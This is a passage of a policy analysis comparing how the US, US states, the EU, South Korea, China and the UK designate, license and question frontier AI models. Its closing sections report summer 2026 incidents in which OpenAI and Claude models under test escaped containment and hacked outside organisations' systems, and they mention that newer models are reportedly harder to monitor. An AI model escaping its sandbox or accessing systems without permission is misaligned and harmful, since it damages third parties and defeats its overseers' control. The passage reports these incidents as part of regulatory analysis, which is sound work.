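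One way the executive branch singles out a model is through classified tests of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, uses these tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order's description of such models doesn't include training compute or skill in fields such as biology. Because the tests are classified, a developer can't run them itself to see whether its model would be covered. It has to ask the government, which shares its assessments "as appropriate".

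The second is a voluntary framework under which developers of such models can give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a company planned to supply its partners on 1 October and everyone else on 1 November, the government could start testing on 1 September. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

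The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to that section, and another section leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. Commerce could therefore demand licences from Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. Developers also can't rely on the disclaimer in court, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

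In early August, an official said the framework was ready (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

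By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the government to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had already seen it, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows the rules can prepare its next model for them. In October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether a participating company may also share its model with a foreign government.

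### Voluntary testing or licensing

A licence, in the ordinary legal sense, is a permission without which an act is unlawful. Anthropic was under a licensing requirement by that definition from 12 to 30 June, because Lutnick demanded an "individually-validated license" in his first letter. The dispute is over whether anyone else has been under such a requirement.

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the main evidence that the practice has spread. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 was partially released, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" for users. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes these statements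 and argues in detail that the framework is voluntary in name only. It argues that once the government had forced one company's models off the market, that company's rivals could no longer treat a request as optional.

Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argued that the GPT-5.6 launch showed Anthropic was not a special case. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the complaint that officials had produced "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and was applied only after release. Lutnick's own wording didn't help the official position. In a post quoted by GovConWire, he wrote on the day the controls ended that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

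Officially, developers may decline to take part. The government maintained that GPT-5.6 did not require its approval, according to *Washington Clears GPT-5.6* (2026), from the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, likewise describes the order as stopping short of licensing and warns that it could leave gaps if major developers stay out. The warning implies that participation is voluntary, since developers could not opt out of a licensing system.

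The official position is legally correct, because OpenAI would have broken no rule by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But it is a much less convincing description of OpenAI's choice, since a competitor had lost its best product overnight two weeks earlier. For the few companies at the frontier, the arrangement probably works much like licensing, though the public evidence covers only two companies over a few weeks. A developer that declined to take part, released a highly capable model and suffered no consequences would be evidence against this view, but no such case is publicly known. Some observers also suspected that Commerce was acting on a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down that label in August. If the observers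 were right, the June order is weaker evidence of how officials would treat other companies.

### What the US route lacks

The four House members asked Lutnick twelve questions, which cover roughly what a written procedure would have contained. They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem first.

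EU law settles most of these questions in advance by setting criteria in Annex XIII and giving a hearing to providers that contest their classification. Anthropic had no comparable hearing before the export controls took effect. The 26 June letter set no standard for future cases, since Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change".

The advantage of the US route is speed. Commerce stopped public access to two models on a Friday evening, while the EU procedure could take months to go from an alert to an order. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to give the government the power to block a dangerous model, subject to rules. A statute could allow an immediate temporary stop followed by a hearing.

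The US route also gives officials little power to demand information. An "is informed" letter stops a company from exporting something, but it doesn't oblige the company to explain how its model works. The executive order mentions access to models but not logs or training data. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the framework may face "more probing questions" about their training data, architecture and safety tests, but a company can avoid those questions by not joining. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Those records might have shown whether anyone had used the Amazon technique in a real attack, but neither the letter nor the executive order gave officials a right to see them.

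Officials instead got promises from Anthropic, which said in its post of 30 June that it would give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for official testing. The commitments are substantial, but they come from one company, and Anthropic describes the industry standard it hopes for as voluntary.

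For a time, the federal government had a right to some of this information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct and question industry for national defence, to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The threshold was initially 10^26 FLOP. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models had performed in adversarial testing. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

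Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that the repeal eliminated a tool designed to reveal the kind of risk that alarmed officials in June 2026. This is partly right, because reports under the old order would have given Commerce written test results from every leading developer, which it could have used to compare Fable 5 with its rivals. But the reports might not have prevented the dispute, since Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and Amazon's researchers still found the jailbreak.

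## Thresholds and approval powers in other laws and bills

California, New York and Illinois have laws for developers of the most advanced AI models, but none gives officials a power like the one Commerce used in June 2026. The laws apply to any company above fixed thresholds for computing power and revenue. Bills before Congress would let the federal government block a particular model. South Korea also uses a compute threshold, and China reviews public AI services one by one. The EU has a second designation procedure, outside the AI Act, based on the number of users.

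| Law or bill | What brings a model or company in | Can an official single out one model? | What the company hands over | Who can stop a release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | No | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | No one, under this law | In force |
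| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | No | Safety framework, registration, incident reports | No one, under this law | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | No | Similar material, plus independent audits from 2028 | No one, under this law | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10^26 FLOP, then tiers by revenue and AI spending | Only in an emergency | Safety framework, incident reports, records for licensed verifiers | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Bill |
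| MONITOR Act | Developing an advanced model | Yes, when deciding on approval | Evidence for independent verifiers | The government, by withholding approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Developing a frontier model | Yes | Access for government evaluators, incident reports | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP and further conditions | Not below the compute line | Results of risk management, documents on request | Science minister, after a breach | In force |
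| China, generative AI rules | Offering the public a service that could sway opinion | Yes, each service has its own review | Security assessment, details of the algorithm | Internet regulator | In force |
| United Kingdom | No legal test for models | No | Only what companies agree to share | No AI regulator | No frontier AI law |
| EU, Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yes, but a service, not a model | User numbers, risk assessments, audit reports, data on request | A national court, in extreme cases | In force |

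### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model at release.

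New York's RAISE Act uses much the same categories as California's law. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), in the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the state has already opened registration for the companies concerned. The main practical difference between the two laws is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. New York gives companies three days from discovery, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A first violation can cost up to $1 million in either state.

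Many alarming events don't count as incidents. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the two laws with a federal draft, points out that the state definitions generally require actual harm. California requires a report of stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The European Commission would treat the theft alone as a serious incident.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. At the federal level, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

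California officials can't bring a model under SB 53 if it falls below the law's compute threshold, even if, for example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP proves unusually good at designing pathogens. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The law's revenue threshold also means that a well-funded laboratory with an exceptional model and few customers has only the lighter duties. However, because these laws use fixed thresholds, officials can't punish a company they dislike by singling out its model.

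California may soon move away from this approach. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state be able to issue emergency shutdown orders and "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. The power to issue shutdown orders would be California's first power aimed at an individual model.

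### Bills before Congress

Congress has passed no equivalent of the state laws. Its most detailed proposal began in June 2026 as a long discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override the state laws on frontier developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomed the move from draft to bill in seven weeks as fast for Congress. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

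The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from California's 10^26 threshold but adds a spending test. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending would count as large under this bill but would have only the lighter duties in California.

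The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is odd, because the Under Secretary is supposed to take better algorithms into account, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. The bill also has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a capable model below the threshold.

Private "independent verification organisations", licensed by the Under Secretary, would assess the very large developers. They would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. That standard could allow a fairly dangerous model if it were useful enough. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the verifiers would see unredacted company records and could refer a danger to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

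The Secretary could then act against a single model, which no state official can do. If the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", he could suspend or limit its development or release. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* says these orders would also cover models a company uses only internally. According to PolicyRisk, provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

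The July bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. Trahan dropped that provision in November. Her revised bill sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, and it adds recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks it covers. Obernolte, the July bill's Republican co-leader, has not yet formally joined the revised version.

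Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on independent organisations to test models. Hashim and his co-authors see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does, though with a statute developers would at least know that they need permission and whom to ask.

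Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet official safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes civil penalties and describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state rules.

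Under the same draft, the Commerce Department's testing centre could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In their view, the draft's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once, so until then SAFE would work much more like FRONTIER than like a licensing law.

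Other members of Congress have proposed narrower powers. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). An order to stop a model achieves little if the developer cannot carry it out quickly, a practical problem that the bill addresses and the licensing proposals can overlook.

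An earlier bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing by the Energy Department and bar them from deploying any system they hadn't submitted. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Because release depends on taking part in the tests, the bill would give the government information about a model but not necessarily the power to block one that tests badly.

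The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, so its reach would depend on how officials read the list. The magazine Reason argued in a November 2026 article that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. If so, the new department would in effect be designating models when it decided which of today's could stay on the market.

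### Who has to prove what

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would be rewritten.

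Anthropic's draft differs most clearly from its rivals when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, tests might suggest that a new model could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus, but the testers might disagree about how much it helps. The developer couldn't release the model under the MONITOR Act while that doubt remained, because it would need approval, but could release it under Anthropic's draft because the government wouldn't have proved its case.

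FRONTIER is closer to Anthropic's draft in that a model can be released unless someone intervenes. But the Secretary could intervene without first persuading a judge, and would have to show less than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The July text defines an imminent risk of this kind as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". On a plain reading, the risk has to exist now, but the catastrophe needn't be close. The Secretary could probably stop the virus model on that basis if he found the more worried testers credible.

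SAFE is harder to classify because it splits the burden of proof. Much of it falls on the developer, who would have to meet the official standards, but the Secretary would have to judge a model unacceptably dangerous before blocking it. The result for the virus model would depend on standards that nobody has written yet. In the EU, who bears the burden depends on whether a model is above or below the compute threshold. The dispute there is only about which duties apply, and the model can stay on sale while it is being resolved.

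Anthropic's experience in June is the best argument for involving a court. A judge would presumably have asked for the facts that Lutnick left out of his letter, and is less likely than a Cabinet secretary to act on a political grudge. But the developer has most of the evidence about its model, so the government would have to build its case from what the company disclosed or outside testers found. Delay is also a bigger problem when the developer publishes the model's weights. A judge can still order a chatbot shut down a week after its launch, but by then thousands of people may have copies of published weights.

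Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. This is right if today's law includes the export-control power that Commerce used, since that took only a letter. The claim is less clearly right if a court would have struck the letter down. FRONTIER's provisional orders look like a better compromise than requiring a trial before any action, because they can stop a release immediately but expire within weeks unless the government does more to justify them.

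The state laws mostly avoid the problem of proving that a model is safe or dangerous before release. The state only has to show that a company broke a rule, for example by missing a reporting deadline. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach, in which companies publish safety frameworks. That consensus already appears to be shifting, since all three of the main newer federal bills would add a power to block models.

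### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet conditions on how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Unlike in the EU, crossing the compute threshold is necessary but not sufficient, so the science ministry can't impose these duties on a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

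A company that qualifies must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the ministry. If officials suspect a breach, they can demand documents, inspect the business and order it to stop or correct the violation. The maximum fine for defying such an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. That amount is trivial for a company that spends billions on training, so any real pressure would have to come from the order itself and the publicity around it.

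China has had something close to prior approval since August 2023. Under its interim measures on generative AI, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Officials read the phrase broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. This is formally a filing, but regulators test the service and can withhold registration, so in practice it works as a licence. The measures do not cover companies that use a model only for internal research.

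This procedure examines every service individually, whatever its training compute, but the tests were designed mainly to control what a service tells its users. Under a 2024 technical standard, a provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering dozens of risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". At least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of sampled questions from a separate list that it should not answer. A model with exceptional hacking skills could therefore pass if it answered acceptably and refused the right questions, and a weak model would fail if its political filters were poor. China has the broadest approval power of any country discussed here, but it does not use that power to measure how dangerous a model's abilities are.

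The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested many leading models by agreement with companies. No law requires developers to submit their models. The government said in July 2024 that it would legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but no such law has passed. If a company declined to cooperate, the institute could not compel access or delay the model's launch.

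Under British competition law, the Competition and Markets Authority can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and then impose rules on how it behaves there. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search, including the AI-written summaries above search results, but left out the Gemini assistant for the time being. The test is lasting market power, so a small company with a dangerous model would not meet it.

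### Counting users

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, sets its threshold for designation by audience size. Platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly user numbers in the EU at least every six months. If a service reaches 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission can designate it as "very large". Four months after designation, the company has to start assessing the service's risks to society, reducing them and paying for independent audits. The Commission can also order the company to give it access to the service's databases and algorithms and explain how they work.

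User numbers are easier to check than capability, and the company has to produce them itself. Designation is also simple to reverse, because a service loses it after staying below 45 million users for a year. But a widely used recipe chatbot could qualify, while a much more capable model with a few hundred corporate customers would not.

ChatGPT doesn't clearly fit any of the law's categories. A chatbot that answers only from its training isn't obviously a platform or a search engine, but one that searches the web might count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still examining the case and had not announced a designation.

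If the Commission designates ChatGPT, the decision will cover the service, not the model behind it. Another company could offer the same model through a smaller app without taking on the extra duties. If OpenAI replaced the model with a far more powerful one, the designation would not change, but OpenAI would have to reassess the service's risks first if the change was likely to have a critical effect on them.

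## Requests for documents and answers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require any provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents and answer questions. It first used this power in August 2026, when it wrote to more than 30 companies. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those tests.

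### What the Commission can request

In the European Commission's online edition, the article covers the documents that a provider draws up under Articles 53 and 55, as well as "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider is complying. Article 53 sets out the ordinary duties, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. A provider should therefore have these documents on file before the Commission asks for them.

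| Document | Who must have it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including how the company trained and tested the model, and the test results | All providers, except those of qualifying open-source models without systemic risk |
| Information for companies that build the model into their own products | The same providers |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | All providers |
| A public summary of the training content | All providers |
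| Records of adversarial tests and serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk |

On a natural reading of the article, the Commission doesn't have to show that it needs these documents, because the word "necessary" applies only to additional information. A provider that never wrote one of the documents can't hand it over, but not having it is evidence of a breach.

Additional information could include internal emails, the minutes of a meeting where managers approved a release, or a written reply to a question that no existing document answers. The Act doesn't define "necessary". EU courts have interpreted the same word in competition law, where they accept a request if the Commission could reasonably suppose, at the time, that the answer would help it decide whether a company had broken the rules. If they apply that test here, the Commission will have wide discretion. Suppose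 it wants to know whether the fictional Orrin Labs protects the weights of its model Tern properly. It could ask which employees can copy the weights and could probably request emails in which the security team warned of a weakness, but it would struggle to justify asking about employees' salaries.

The Commission also doesn't need to suspect a breach before making a request, since the purpose of a request is to assess compliance. But Article 91 applies only to providers, so the Commission can't use it to question a cloud company that hosts the model, an outside laboratory that tested it or the victim of an incident, even if they know more than the provider.

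### How a formal request works

The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The Act doesn't describe what happens in the dialogue. The obvious use for it is to find out which records exist, so that the Commission can request particular test reports instead of all of the company's safety documents.

The Commission must state in its request the legal basis and purpose, the information it wants, the deadline and the possible fines. The company's lawyers can compare each question with the stated purpose and object to any that seem unrelated. Article 91 sets no minimum deadline.

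The scientific panel can't demand information from a company directly, but it can ask the Commission to do so. The panel has to give reasons, and the information must be "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's tasks, such as warning the AI Office about a dangerous model. This could help when the panel lacks the test results to prove its suspicion that a model below the compute threshold is unusually capable.

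The provider or its EU representative must then supply the information. Lawyers can answer on a client's behalf, but the client remains "fully responsible" for mistakes and omissions. An incomplete answer can break the rules even if everything in it is true, for example if the Commission asks for all tests of Tern's hacking abilities and Orrin sends only nine of the ten reports.

Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, the European Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A company that hides a damaging document may therefore face investigation again after the case is closed.

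### Informal talks

In the first year of the rules on general-purpose models, the AI Office couldn't compel answers and relied on technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission said these dialogues would continue after August 2026 and, "if anything", intensify.

A company breaches Article 91 if it ignores a formal request from the Commission, but not if it ignores a question in one of these talks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made the same distinction before the new powers took effect. She said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory", Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

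Informal talks still have advantages for both sides. Engineers can explain in an hour a test that lawyers would need weeks to describe in writing, and the AI Office can ask follow-up questions immediately. A company that cooperates may also avoid a formal request. Virkkunen said the first round of requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This gives companies a reason to talk, but outsiders can't tell whether a company avoided a request because it had good practices or because it handled the talks well.

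### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

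The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, though it can be fined for a misleading reply, and the Commission must issue a formal decision to compel an answer. Under Article 91, which has no such category, the provider "shall supply" what the Commission requests. The Commission still seems to be using a similar sequence. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

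Virkkunen described the topics in two speeches in October, which Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes. On 9 October she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In Dublin five days later, she listed their subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Her August interview with Euractiv explains what she meant:

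- **Security.** The Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models and the buildings and machines that run them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. In her speech to the panel, Virkkunen added the question of whether models run in environments that they can't break out of.
- **External evaluation.** It asked how much access companies give outside testers and what they do with the testers' safety recommendations.
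- **Monitoring.** It asked how companies keep track of what people do with a model after its release.

The Commission also asked about copyright and training data in letters to developers that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered its earlier informal questions about copyright. Euractiv reported that many companies had published only sketchy summaries or none. A missing summary is the easiest breach for the AI Office to prove, because it only has to check the company's website.

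Press accounts differ on how many companies had to answer the security questions. Euractiv links the figure of more than 30 companies to the copyright requests, but the Reuters report in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) links it to safety and security. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which may explain the difference. If so, many of those companies offer ordinary models, and a smaller group had to explain how they prevent model theft and escape.

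The requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission didn't name the companies when it confirmed the requests on 1 September. Virkkunen later identified OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

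The Commission has published neither the questions nor the answers, so outsiders can't judge how much it learned. It also has to decide which answers to believe. An open letter from three civil-society groups argues that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things such as training compute and test results. Any written request has this weakness, because a company can run a test badly, report the result honestly and still mislead the regulator.

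The AI Office has some ways to detect a false answer. Mätzler notes that the Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for companies that build products on someone else's model. An employee who knows about the tenth test report could tell the Office.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The first requests went out a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models being tested had entered real organisations' systems without permission.

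OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" and that OpenAI promised to support a joint investigation. The incident also affected Hugging Face customers in the EU.

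Anthropic then reviewed records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three more cases. In each, a Claude model reached the internet from a test that was supposed to keep it away from real systems, and gained access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, does not treat the problem as unique to one company and encourages other laboratories to do similar reviews.

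Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusion. A regulator that waited for victims to complain would probably have learned of only one of Anthropic's cases. The evidence of the other two was in Anthropic's own files, and the company found it only because it went looking after OpenAI's announcement.

On 31 July, senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

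### Further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. The companies' own announcements had described what went wrong in some detail, but a formal request lets the regulator, rather than the company, choose what information to include.

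Uuk summarises the questions as a Commission spokesperson later described them. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The question about the number of incidents may be the most useful. Scientific panel members who met Virkkunen in October were concerned that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. A company has little reason to volunteer a minor escape that no outsider noticed. Once the Commission has asked for a total, omitting such an escape is itself a breach, whether or not the incident-reporting rules required the company to disclose it.

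By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies received from both".

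Opening proceedings would be the first formal step towards a fine. It would add little to the Commission's ability to collect evidence, because the implementing regulation lets it use its investigative powers beforehand, so the companies could receive compulsory questions in October even though neither was under formal investigation. Opening proceedings would also show other developers that the Commission believes it has a case, despite the argument that the Act doesn't cover what happened.

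### Whether the Act covers models under test

Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market or into service. According to the Euronews report, the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during testing, before the models reached the EU market. If the exemption applies, the companies may have broken other laws, such as those against hacking, but not the AI Act.

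Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. In his view, legislators never foresaw the problem.

The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, with the aim of gathering data. An accidental escape fits that definition badly, even though the hacked systems were real, because neither company intended to test its model on those organisations.

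A European Commission official who spoke to Euronews anonymously said that the Commission won't enforce the AI Act in the testing phase, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why someone should be responsible for the damage, but it does little to show that the Act applies. Most of the Act's duties for models begin when a company supplies a model commercially, and OpenAI didn't supply anything to Hugging Face by hacking it.

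A better argument is that the companies had to assess risks properly even while the models were still in testing. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this view, the company's decision to run a dangerous test without adequate containment was the breach, and would have been one even if the model had never got out. The hack is evidence of how poor that decision was.

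The text of the Act gives this argument some support, because the risks that providers must assess under Article 55 include those from a model's development. In July, before the Anthropic incidents became public, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that companies must evaluate advanced models and assess safeguards before placing them on the EU market. That duty would mean little if the Act exempted everything before release. In October, she told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire life cycle.

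Scannell's side can reply that only a model's provider has these duties, and a company becomes a model's provider by putting that model on the market. Being the provider of the models behind ChatGPT doesn't make OpenAI the provider of every experimental model in its laboratory. The Commission may be able to overcome this objection if the tested models came from the same large training run as models already on sale, because its guidelines treat all such versions as one model. The companies' public statements don't settle whether they did.

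Scannell is probably right about the escape itself, but the Commission has the better case on risk assessment. Timing complicates that case, because the duties had applied to new models since August 2025 but the incidents came to light before the Commission could impose fines. It would have a stronger case if it focused on what the companies did afterwards.

The exemption is a weaker objection to a request than to a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, and the Commission may ask for the information it needs to assess whether they are complying. That should include facts that determine whether the exemption applies, such as which training run a tested model came from. A company could refuse, arguing that its internal tests are outside the Commission's authority, and an EU court might eventually decide. Both companies have replied, so neither appears to have tried this.

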